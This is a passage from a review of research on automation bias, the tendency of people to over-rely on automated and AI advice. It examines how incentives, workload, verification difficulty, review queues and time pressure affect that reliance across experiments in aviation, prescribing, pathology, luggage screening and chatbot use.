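Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to make judgments they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their real work, such as having medical students label articles by topic. Three more tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.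 The groups with automation bias add up to ten studies instead of nine, so the counts are approximate, but the pattern is still striking.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a large part of the automation bias in earlier studies could come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That is plausible, but the expert studies differed from the others in several ways. Experts know more, so they can often judge a case from the raw data and notice a nonsensical recommendation that an equally motivated crowd worker might miss.

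Pay can also affect how much online workers check. If they receive a fixed amount for each task, every minute spent checking reduces their hourly pay. They may therefore skip checks to earn more, not because they think the outcome is unimportant. A bonus for accuracy would give them a financial reason to check without making the task more meaningful.

Most of the studies that found automation bias also used prediction tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche note that predictions are harder than diagnoses and that the data often lack important information. Someone who has to predict reoffending from a short list of facts may have little evidence that contradicts the AI, so accepting its answer may be reasonable. Some of what these studies counted as automation bias may therefore not have been bias.

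Working on a familiar task does not always protect experts either. Mosier's pilots flew scenarios much like their normal work and still followed the false warning. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, professional breast-screening readers recalled fewer cancers when the software had failed to mark them. Neither group was handling a real emergency or a patient awaiting the result, so experts may have less at stake in a study than at work. They still bring their knowledge, habits and some professional pride to it.

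Online workers in Haduong and Smith's study used advice better when they had more to lose, which supports the idea that incentives explain part of the difference between them and experts. To measure how much, researchers would have to give both groups the same cases and the same AI advice, and vary the payment for accuracy within each group. If higher payment closed most of the gap, motivation would be the likely cause. If it made the online workers check for longer but they still accepted the same wrong answers, they probably lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

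## Workload and competing tasks

A heavier workload makes it harder to spare the time and attention to check automated advice, even when higher stakes make the check more valuable. "Workload" can mean several things. A radiologist may have to answer the phone while reading a scan, so two tasks compete for her attention. She may have 80 scans in her queue instead of 20. The decision may be difficult because a tumour is faint. Or the software's advice may be hard to verify because she would have to find and compare scans from three other hospitals.

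A difficult decision can be easy to verify. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 works is quick. Verifying that an aid has missed nothing is often much harder than verifying what it reports. If software reports an unusual clause on page 12 of a contract, a lawyer can check that page, but if it reports none, she has to read the whole contract to be sure.

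Task load is the work that a job imposes. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited capacity that the work takes up, and researchers often measure it by asking people how demanding a task was. The two can differ because people partly decide how much of the imposed work to do. For example, a pharmacist with a long queue who approves everything without reading it has a heavy task load but a fairly low mental workload.

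### Three tasks at once

The best-known evidence on competing tasks comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in its two experiments, which used a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments in more detail.

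In that experiment, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target centred, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. At the same time, they supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges for faults and corrected those it detected. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

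One group used automation with constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes for some people and nine for others. The other group's automation alternated between these two levels, so on average both groups had about the same number of missed faults to find. People with constant automation found 33% of the faults it missed, while people with variable automation found 82%. In the second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people found nearly all the missed faults with either kind of automation.

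Competing tasks seem to have caused misses only when the automation behaved consistently. The variable group did the same three tasks and found most of the faults. Both groups had also detected faults well during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. The comparison between one task and three is weaker than the comparison between the two groups, because it relies on separate experiments.

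The most puzzling result is that people whose automation missed seven of 16 faults every ten minutes caught no larger a share of the missed faults than people whose automation missed two. If people checked according to how often the aid was wrong, the first group should have checked much more. There were probably only about six people at each level of reliability, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Still, it is hard to explain the first group's many misses as the result of justified trust in the automation.

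Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference between constant and variable automation from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. According to Langer, people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view becomes harder to change if the device keeps behaving the same way. Variable automation would prevent this because it has no stable pattern. This explanation concerns what people believe about the automation, so it doesn't by itself explain why the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task.

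Two to seven failures every ten minutes is also far more than would be acceptable in any real cockpit. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran a version in which the automation failed only once. People who had other tasks to do were again more likely to miss the failure than people who only monitored, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. With only one failure, participants could not learn from earlier ones, so this version is closer to supervising a reliable system at work.

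### Where the attention went

The usual explanation is that people actively move their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Participants have to move the joystick to control the target, while the automation mostly handles the gauges, so the gauges are the obvious thing to check less often. On this account, people with no other tasks keep watching the gauges because nothing else needs their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gave attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias.

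The constant group watched the gauges less but gained nothing measurable on its other tasks, although it should have if that explanation is right. In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the constant and variable groups in tracking or fuel management. They took this as evidence that the variable group had not detected more faults by neglecting its other work.

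The measures may have been too crude to pick up a gain. Another experiment in the same report fully automated one of the three tasks at a time for three groups of six people. Tracking improved when the gauges or fuel were automated, so the tracking measure could detect the effect of attention freed from another task. However, practice generally reduced such benefits. By the later part of the longer experiment, participants may have been tracking about as well as they could, so extra attention would have made no difference. Fuel management varied so much between people that a modest gain would have been hard to detect.

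Alternatively, the spared attention may not have gone to any task. People may have stopped watching the gauges closely and let their minds wander, or kept looking at them without taking much in, as some participants in Manzey's life-support simulation did. Scores on the other tasks cannot distinguish these possibilities. Recording eye movements would show whether people looked at the gauges less, but not what they noticed when they looked.

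The distinction matters for Moray's defence of operators. Neglecting a gauge may be a good choice if it helps the operator fly better. If their flying doesn't improve, they have monitored the gauge less well for no visible benefit, unless the benefit was simply less effort.

Giving operators back some of the automated work can help them monitor automation, even though it adds to their workload. In adaptive task allocation, the computer moves a task between the person and the machine during the job, based either on a model of when the operator will need help or on how well the operator is performing. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that both methods improved people's monitoring of automation. This suggests that poor monitoring isn't caused only by the amount of work. A period of manual work may help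 by reminding people what the gauges look like when something is wrong.

### Bias in a single task

Software can mislead a doctor even when her only task, in the ordinary sense, is to read one scan. This is hard to reconcile with the view that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks, which most human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, held for a long time.

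Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed both literatures to find what the single tasks that showed automation bias had in common. They identified 890 papers and kept 40, only six of them from health care. They included only studies whose participants could have done the task manually and could have verified the automation. For each task, they noted whether it was the only one participants had and rated how complex it was to verify the aid.

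They found automation bias in single tasks, typically ones that involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and in which the aid was complex to verify. This suggests a way to reconcile the two literatures. A single gauge whose pointer should be in the middle takes little effort to check, so people neglect it only when other tasks compete for their attention. A scan or a list of interacting drugs can take up a great deal of attention alone. In either case, checking takes more capacity than the person has left, or at least more than they want to use.

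That is plausible, but the review supports it only indirectly. Diagnosis differs from monitoring in many ways besides the effort of checking. Diagnostic aids give specific answers that can suggest what to look for, and people who are unsure of a diagnosis have more reason to defer. Few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than without it, so some apparent automation bias may have reflected the difficulty of the tasks. Lyell and Coiera describe the literature as fragmented. The number of tasks also depends partly on how they are described, since prescribing eight drugs could count as one task or eight.

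*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that more directly varied the effort of checking. In the easier monitoring tasks, people watched gauges with the dangerous range marked on them. In the harder ones, they watched bare numbers and had to remember the critical values for four different kinds of reading. Monitoring was worse in the harder tasks. People made much the same decision in both, whether a reading was out of range, so this is fairly good evidence that verification difficulty has an effect. The result less clearly shows automation bias, because people might also misread bare numbers more often without automation.

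### Three prescriptions or eight

Lyell and colleagues tested the effect of load in an electronic-prescribing experiment. Each of the 120 medical students worked through nine patient scenarios, each containing one dangerous prescription that the student was supposed to leave out. In three scenarios, the software correctly warned about that prescription. In another three, it gave no warning about it but raised a false alarm about a safe drug. In the remaining three, there was no software support. Throughout, students had a drug reference that was sufficient to check every prescription.

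Simple scenarios had three drugs to prescribe and three other facts that might matter, such as an allergy or a test result. Complex ones had eight drugs and nine other facts. In a further set of simple scenarios, a task interrupted the students while they looked up drug information. They had to find three facts and remember them to calculate a dose.

The table gives the percentage of students who made each error.

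| Scenario | Missed the dangerous drug, no software | Missed it, faulty software | Withheld a safe drug, no software | Withheld it, faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8 | 79.2 | 3.3 | 69.2 |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8 | 79.3 | 6.0 | 59.5 |
| Complex | 48.3 | 75.0 | 12.5 | 64.2 |

The faulty software had a clear effect in every row. Across all three kinds of scenario, it raised the rate of missed dangerous prescriptions from 49.1% to 77.8%. The paper reports this as "28.7% more", but the difference is 28.7 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 58%. The paper also reports an 86.6% increase in errors, which is a relative figure and covers all prescribing errors, including copying slips unrelated to the experiment's traps.

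Higher workload, by contrast, did not increase the effect. With faulty software, students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in complex scenarios than in simple ones, but the differences were well within chance. Interruptions made no significant difference either. The researchers point out that half-finished orders stayed on the screen and students had plenty of time to resume them. Interruptions would be a much harsher test on a hospital ward, where they may take the doctor to another patient.

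The researchers suspect that their complex scenarios were not difficult enough. Without software, students missed almost as many dangerous prescriptions in simple scenarios as in complex ones, so the extra drugs and facts barely made the errors harder to find. They had also planned for a sample that could detect a difference of 25 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 points.

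However, the complex scenarios were much more work. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same students, gives a median time of 5 minutes 25 seconds for complex scenarios and 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple ones. The students also found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding. So the manipulation raised both task load and mental workload, even if it left the errors about as hard to detect.

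The types of error students made give another reason to take the result seriously. A student had to look up only one drug to check a false alarm, whether the list contained three or eight, but might have had to look up every drug when the software gave no alarm. If harder verification increases automation bias, longer lists should have increased missed errors but had little effect on how often students followed false alarms. The table shows no such pattern. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, since eight drugs may still be manageable and most students already missed the error with three.

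### What the students looked up

The logs suggest that students who used the drug reference did not spend much more time on it when they had more drugs to check, a pattern not visible in the error rates. They spent 33.6% of their time on the reference in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. Combined with the median times, these shares come very roughly to 55 seconds of reading for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight, or 18 and 8 seconds per drug.

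Yet they were about as likely to open the entry for the drug that mattered. Perhaps they recognised which prescriptions looked suspicious and skipped the rest. If so, they coped with the extra load sensibly, and total reading time would make them look more careless than they were. Or perhaps they read each entry more hastily, and this did little harm because the crucial warning was easy to find or because they were already missing so much.

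The software also reduced checking. Students spent an estimated 34% of their time on the reference without software, 26.6% with faulty software and 18.2% with correct software. They were less likely to open the entry for the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it than when they had no software. Even among students who looked up a drug after a false alarm, about 46% still withheld it, although the reference contradicted the alarm.

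*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* summarises a separate analysis of the same experiment. The analysis was meant to test whether high cognitive load caused automation bias, and it measured how demanding the students found the scenarios. Students who missed the dangerous prescription reported significantly lower load than students who caught it.

Despite appearances, this may be compatible with Lyell and Coiera's conclusion that automation bias goes with cognitive load. A student who reads the drug reference and compares it with the patient's history does more mental work than one who lets the software do it. Checking raises the load that people report, so an operator who relies on an aid to avoid a heavy load may report a light one. Researchers who look for overload by asking people afterwards how hard they worked may therefore miss those who avoided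 the work. To test whether load causes automation bias, researchers need to vary the load themselves, for instance by randomly giving some students a second task.

### When the decision is difficult

People have reason to rely more on an aid when a decision is hard, because they are more likely to be wrong on their own. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time about easy cases and 60% of the time about difficult ones, and software is right 80% of the time about both. If she cannot combine its reasoning with hers, she should ignore it in easy cases and follow it in difficult ones. Relying more on the software for difficult decisions is therefore poor evidence of bias unless she also neglects evidence that would have shown it to be wrong.

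The experiments disagree on whether difficulty increases reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. In a simulated warehouse, making the work harder did not change how often they used it, possibly because it did not change their confidence in their own ability. When participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third experiment, use depended on how much workload people perceived.

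Patton's results suggest that imposed difficulty affects people mainly when they notice it. An experiment by Schwark and colleagues is consistent with this. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that people searching for a target were more likely to use an aid when the experimenters labelled the task difficult, whatever its actual difficulty. When the tasks labelled difficult also carried higher rewards, people tended to rely more on themselves. A manager who tells staff that a case is hard may therefore change how much they use the software, whether or not the case is hard.

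Goddard and colleagues studied errors, which the results above do not cover. In their study of family doctors, which the prescribing paper discusses, case difficulty had no effect on how often the doctors followed wrong advice. The cases did differ in difficulty, since the doctors were significantly less accurate without software on difficult cases than on medium ones.

Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to judge whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse, with advice from an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. Advice helped more on the difficult shapes, though even correct advice generally did not make people process the shapes more efficiently than they did alone. The researchers excluded four students who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the more accurate aid was wrong, on the grounds that these students were not engaging with the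 task. That may be true, but they could also have been the four most inclined to follow the aid, so excluding them limits what the study shows about over-reliance.

### The 70% threshold

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled results from earlier experiments on diagnostic aids. They found that when an aid's reliability was below about 70%, people tended to do worse with it than without it, even though they could have ignored it. Zhang and colleagues put this threshold at 70–75%.

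Wickens and Dixon also found that an aid's reliability made more difference when workload was high. A simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose a person adopts the aid's answer in some share of cases, chosen at random, and works out the rest alone. Their overall accuracy is then

share adopted × aid's accuracy + share worked out alone × person's accuracy

In this invented example, a busier person adopts the aid's answer more often.

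| Situation | Person alone | With a 60% aid | With a 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light load, adopts 20% of answers | 80% | 76% | 82% |
| Heavy load, adopts 70% of answers | 80% | 66% | 87% |
| Heavy load that also impairs own work, adopts 70% | 55% | 58.5% | 79.5% |

Someone with time to spare mostly ignores the aid, so the difference between a good aid and a bad one is only 6 points. For the busy person in the second row, the difference is 21 points, because that person gains more from the good aid and loses more from the bad one.

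The third row shows why 70% cannot be a fixed break-even point for all aids. When a heavy load reduces the person's own accuracy to 55%, even the 60% aid helps a little. The break-even point in this calculation is the accuracy the person would have had alone, which depends on the person, the task and the load. An estimate averaged over many experiments is a useful warning about poor aids, but a hospital that wants to know whether its software helps has to measure how well its own staff do without it.

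The flight-simulation results fit this pattern. The weaker automation caught nine in 16 faults, or 56%. If its users found a third of the rest, as the constant group did overall, the person and automation together caught about 71%. These users had detected faults well when they did all three tasks by hand, so they may well have been better off without automation. They could have ignored it and watched the gauges themselves, but they evidently didn't do so with two other tasks to do.

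The threshold also concerns overall performance, not bias. An aid can improve performance even when people follow many of its mistakes, as in Skitka's flight task. People are safer on average with an aid that is right 95% of the time than with one that is right 60% of the time, but they get less practice at noticing when it is wrong.

### Long queues and AI output

A long queue differs from competing tasks because the operator can give each case her full attention. However, checking a case delays everyone behind it. Two extra minutes on one scan add ten minutes of total waiting if five patients are in the queue, and 100 minutes if there are 50. The same check therefore causes more total delay when the queue is longer, even if there is no deadline and the cases are no harder.

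This kind of load is increasingly relevant to people who review AI output. The number of patients limits how many scans a radiology department receives, but an AI system can draft letters, code or summaries much faster than a person can read them. The software meant to save work then determines how much checking there is. Its output may also be hard to verify, because readers cannot tell from a fluent summary what it left out. A reviewer then faces both a long queue and difficult checks, and an experiment that varies only one of these might understate the problem.

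The prescribing experiment is the closest comparison because its complex scenarios mostly added more items of the same kind. Students spent about the same total time reading, so they spent less on each drug. Their error rates with faulty software did not rise in these scenarios, but without software they wrongly withheld more safe drugs. However, the list had only eight items, and students knew how much work remained. Someone with 200 AI drafts to review may start by reading each one and end by approving them at a glance, especially if the first 100 were fine.

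Research on newer AI systems shows that automation bias persists. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 paper, cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. To find out how the number of cases affects this bias, researchers would need to give reviewers the same cases, with the same errors planted both early and late in the queue, vary only the number of cases waiting, and record how long each reviewer spends on the evidence. If reviewers with longer queues missed more of the early errors, seeing the queue would be affecting how they worked. If the difference appeared only later, fatigue or growing trust in the AI would be a better explanation.

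## Time pressure

Time pressure is a limit on the time for viewing, deciding or responding that is shorter than the person would choose. It can rush someone who has a single case and no competing tasks. This differs from having a long queue, where each check takes time from other cases even if nobody sets a deadline. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on an aid more or less, partly because researchers have limited different parts of the task.

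### Viewing, deciding and responding

A viewing limit restricts how long the evidence is available, as when a suitcase moves off a screener's X-ray display. The person then has poorer evidence, and thinking longer afterwards cannot recover what they failed to see. A good aid becomes more valuable because the person's own judgment is worse.

A deciding limit restricts how long the person can think after the evidence or the advice arrives. The evidence may be just as good, but the person has less time to compare it with the advice. This should favour whichever answer is already in place, which is the aid's if the advice came first, or the person's own if they have already committed to a view.

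A response limit is a deadline for submitting an answer, so people must look at the evidence, consult the aid and type their answer before it passes. Its effect also depends on what happens when time runs out. Someone who is still checking at the deadline is counted as agreeing with the aid if the system accepts its recommendation by default, or as making a mistake if the system records a blank as an error.

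A ten-second countdown on an X-ray image usually imposes all three limits at once. It also matters whether the limit applies to each case or to a batch. Someone with 20 minutes for 20 cases can use less time on easy cases and more on hard ones, but someone with one minute per case cannot.

### Two opposite predictions

The usual prediction is that people in a hurry rely more on the aid, because checking takes time they don't have and a rushed check is less likely to reveal an error. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, add an argument from anchoring, people's tendency to start from the first figure they see and adjust away from it. If an AI recommendation is the starting point and adjusting takes effort, people with less time should end up closer to it.

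Time pressure could instead lead people to ignore the aid, because consulting it also takes time. Suppose someone has 30 seconds to solve a problem, and solving it alone takes 25 seconds while asking a chatbot takes 20. They don't have time for both, so if they trust their own reasoning, they won't ask. But if the advice is already on the screen, reading it takes about a second, so they have little reason to skip it. The same deadline could therefore increase reliance with one interface and reduce it with another.

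### Searching for targets

Rice and colleagues reported in 2008 that people depended more on automation under time pressure. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes the same result in a simulated drone task, in which participants looked for targets with a diagnostic aid.

Relying more on automation under time pressure can improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply with the aid and did as well as it or better, because the pressure corrected under-reliance. The later paper itself found this benefit only when targets were hard to find.

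Time pressure had no such effect in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021). In this study, 45 novices searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. They saw the whole image for a fifth of a second and then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse. In half of the trials, an aid that was 85% accurate indicated beforehand whether the bag contained a threat.

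Participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly with the longer time limit and 83.7% with the shorter one. The aid did not significantly change the effect of time pressure on their accuracy, speed or how much of the image they uncovered. Rieger and colleagues suggest that their time limit was milder than those in the earlier experiments. Participants were also slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had good reason not to rely on it.

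Two details weaken this null result. The aid missed only one threat in each block of 60 bags, so the experiment could provide very little evidence about omission errors. The researchers also excluded three participants, all from the 5-second group, who in the second half had either not responded or decided without uncovering any of the image. If any of them had the aid in that half, deciding without looking may have been extreme dependence on it.

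In another of the group's experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that time pressure reduces reliance. But Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, describe what is evidently the same experiment as showing increased reliance, because people with the aid searched less of the image when they had less time. However, people also search less under time pressure when they have no aid. The experiment would show increased reliance only if the aid reduced searching more under time pressure than it did without time pressure.

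### Advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether the order of advice and judgment matters. Online participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to choose a medicine for each sick alien. The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that worked but treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

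Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others had to answer before they saw it. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timers or with a clock for the session and a 60-second countdown for each patient. The countdown was a suggested limit that participants could overrun. The last column of the table gives the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants adopted.

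| Condition | Seconds per patient | Average score | Bad advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| No AI, timer | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice first, timer | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

The timer significantly increased the adoption of bad advice when people saw the advice first, but only slightly when they gave their own answer first. This is the clearest evidence that time pressure can make people rely more on bad advice, and that answering first gives some protection.

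However, the rise from 41% to 59% probably overstates the AI's influence. Swaroop and colleagues counted every case in which a participant gave the same bad answer as the AI, but people working alone would sometimes give that answer anyway. These coincidences may have become more common under the timer, because the average score of people working alone fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

Participants who saw the advice first scored about 0.61 points per minute without the timer and 1.08 with it, because they worked almost twice as fast and scored nearly as well on each patient. When the aim is to treat as many patients as possible, accepting more bad advice could be a reasonable trade-off for that speed, although it would harm the patients who receive the wrong medicine.

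In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. They did not adopt bad advice significantly more often under the timer (51% to 56% with advice first). Once people had worked under the timer, they kept up the pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. This carryover also suggests that a rushed hour could affect how someone works for the rest of the shift.

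People who adopted more bad advice in the first half of the session tended to adopt more in the second half too. Short personality questionnaires only weakly predicted how much bad advice a person adopted. In an exploratory analysis of people under time pressure, those who relied heavily on the AI scored 70% on hard puzzles when they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 55% when they saw the advice first.

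Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated two time limits that most experiments combine, one for observing the problem and one for making the final decision. Participants always gave a first answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of observation time depended on the task. Participants were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time to make the final decision, as one would expect if people keep their first answers unless they have time to reconsider them.

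### How often and how badly

Time pressure could increase the frequency of automation bias, which is how often it leads to an error, or its severity, which is how far the resulting answers are from the truth. A yes-or-no task can measure only frequency, but Rosbach and colleagues could measure both because their pathology experts estimated percentages of tumour cells. The experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

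Wrong advice overturned a correct first answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) each. But in these cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe, but they report the comparison only descriptively. The groups differed by 8.4 points, with 19 estimates in each group and a spread of about 20 points in each. That difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Severity also depends on how wrong the AI was. An expert who accepts a prediction that is 40 points off will make a larger error than an equally careful expert who accepts one that is 15 points off.

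The experts also moved closer to the AI's predictions under time pressure, a result that does not depend on those 38 cases. The average normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. But haste could raise this score without any increase in reliance, because the measure ignores direction and random changes push it up. The experts' hurried estimates were noisier. Without the AI, their average error was 13.6 points with no countdown and 15.3 with one.

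On the whole, the AI still helped experts who were short of time. Their average error with its predictions was 12.2 points under the countdown, lower than when they worked without the AI and had unlimited time. The severity of an error matters more for some purposes than others. If a laboratory needs to know only whether tumour cells exceed 25%, an estimate just below 25% leads to the same decision as one far below it. But other tests have different thresholds, and a larger error is more likely to put the estimate on the wrong side of several of them.

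### Asking a chatbot in 30 seconds

Participants in all these experiments saw the advice without asking for it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead gave people an optional chatbot. They were studying "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

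Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access to it scored 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time.

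The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide than the 80% figure to how many errors the chatbot caused, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people often give unaided. Someone who followed the chatbot might have read its explanation carefully and found it convincing, so following it does not show how little they scrutinised its answer.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question and the rest had unlimited time. The time limit did not increase reliance. People opened the chat on 49.9% of questions with the limit and 53.9% without it. Once they had opened it, they followed faulty advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it, and correct advice 67.4% of the time with the limit and 80.3% without it. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, so some people may have read correct advice but not entered the answer in time.

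Shaw and Nave nevertheless report that time pressure increased surrender. In their pooled analysis, the odds of following faulty advice, rather than rejecting it and answering correctly, roughly tripled under time pressure, although the estimate was very imprecise. But the share of people who rejected faulty advice and still answered incorrectly also rose by about 8 percentage points, to 13.8%. The odds would rise even if people rejected the chatbot's advice as often as before but no longer had time to find the right answer, so the increase is weak evidence that the deadline made them more deferential.

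A third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more selective about following advice. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and also followed correct advice slightly more often. The money may have made them try harder, and they probably learned from the feedback that the chatbot was often wrong. The experiment did not test money and feedback separately or impose a deadline, so it does not show whether either would help people in a hurry.

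Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more affected by whether the chatbot was right. People who enjoyed effortful thinking and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less affected. In the time-pressure experiment, though, only trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot, and none of the three traits significantly changed the effect of the deadline. Participants rated their trust after the task, so a good experience with the chatbot may have raised the trust of those who had followed it.

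### One hour or four

Deadlines for longer projects work differently again, because people can decide which parts to hand over. In Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, 40 experienced developers built web applications with any AI tools they liked, within either one hour or four. The researchers recorded the steps each developer took and used a language model to estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the fraction of steps saved:

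offloading score = (steps without AI − steps with AI) ÷ steps without AI

A developer who takes 10 steps for a job that would otherwise take 16 scores 6 ÷ 16, or about 0.38. The average was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit. Two simpler measures, the fraction of AI-written code the developers kept and how demanding they found the work, did not differ significantly between the two limits.

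Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used the experiment to check that their measure could detect the increase. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the effect than one designed to test it. A high score also doesn't indicate whether the AI's code was wrong.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how each study measured the effect of time pressure. In the last column, "wrong advice" includes second-best recommendations in the alien task.

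| Study | Limit | Own answer first? | Reliance under pressure | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 seconds per bag | No | No clear change | Not reported separately |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Advisory 60 seconds per puzzle | No | Not reported separately | More |
| Swaroop and colleagues | The same | Yes | Not reported separately | Slightly more |
| Cao and colleagues | Time for the final decision | Yes | Less | Not reported separately |
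| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds per image | Yes, two weeks earlier | More | No change in frequency |
| Shaw and Nave | 30 seconds per question | No | Slightly less use of the chat | No clear change |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | One or four hours per project | No | More | Not measured |

Time pressure seems most likely to increase reliance when the advice is already in view and the person has not yet formed an answer. It has less effect, or reduces reliance, when people must spend time asking for advice or changing their minds. The pathologists are only a partial exception, because they had given their first answers two weeks earlier and may have forgotten them.

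The aid's accuracy also matters. Rice and Keller's participants had a highly reliable aid and gained by following it, while the luggage screeners' aid was no more accurate than they were. If people respond sensibly to time pressure, they should rely more on the better aid, so the two results are compatible. Some of the studies measured only overall reliance, not how often people followed wrong advice.

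### When the evidence has gone

The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues is a useful test of this explanation. Its 129 online participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants had unlimited time to answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer, without seeing the photographs again. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

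The time limit applied only to viewing. It weakened the participants' own judgment, and the aid was far better than they were, so it was sensible for them to rely on the aid more when they had seen less. They did so, changing their answer on 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view.

Much of that increase came from participants disagreeing with the system more often. Their first answers were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10, so the system had more mistakes to correct when they had less time. Even if they had switched in the same proportion of disagreements, the extra disagreements would have raised the figure from 14.8% to about 17%. Their final accuracy was almost the same in the two conditions, at 77.6% and 79.8%.

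The system was wrong on only two trials in each condition. On those trials, its advice reduced the number of correct answers by 44.4% after a 2-second view, 45.3% after 5 seconds and 31.1% after 10. The pattern suggests that time pressure made people more vulnerable to wrong advice, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few trials, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The percentages may also exaggerate the pattern, because participants with less viewing time started with fewer correct answers, so losing the same number produced a larger percentage drop.

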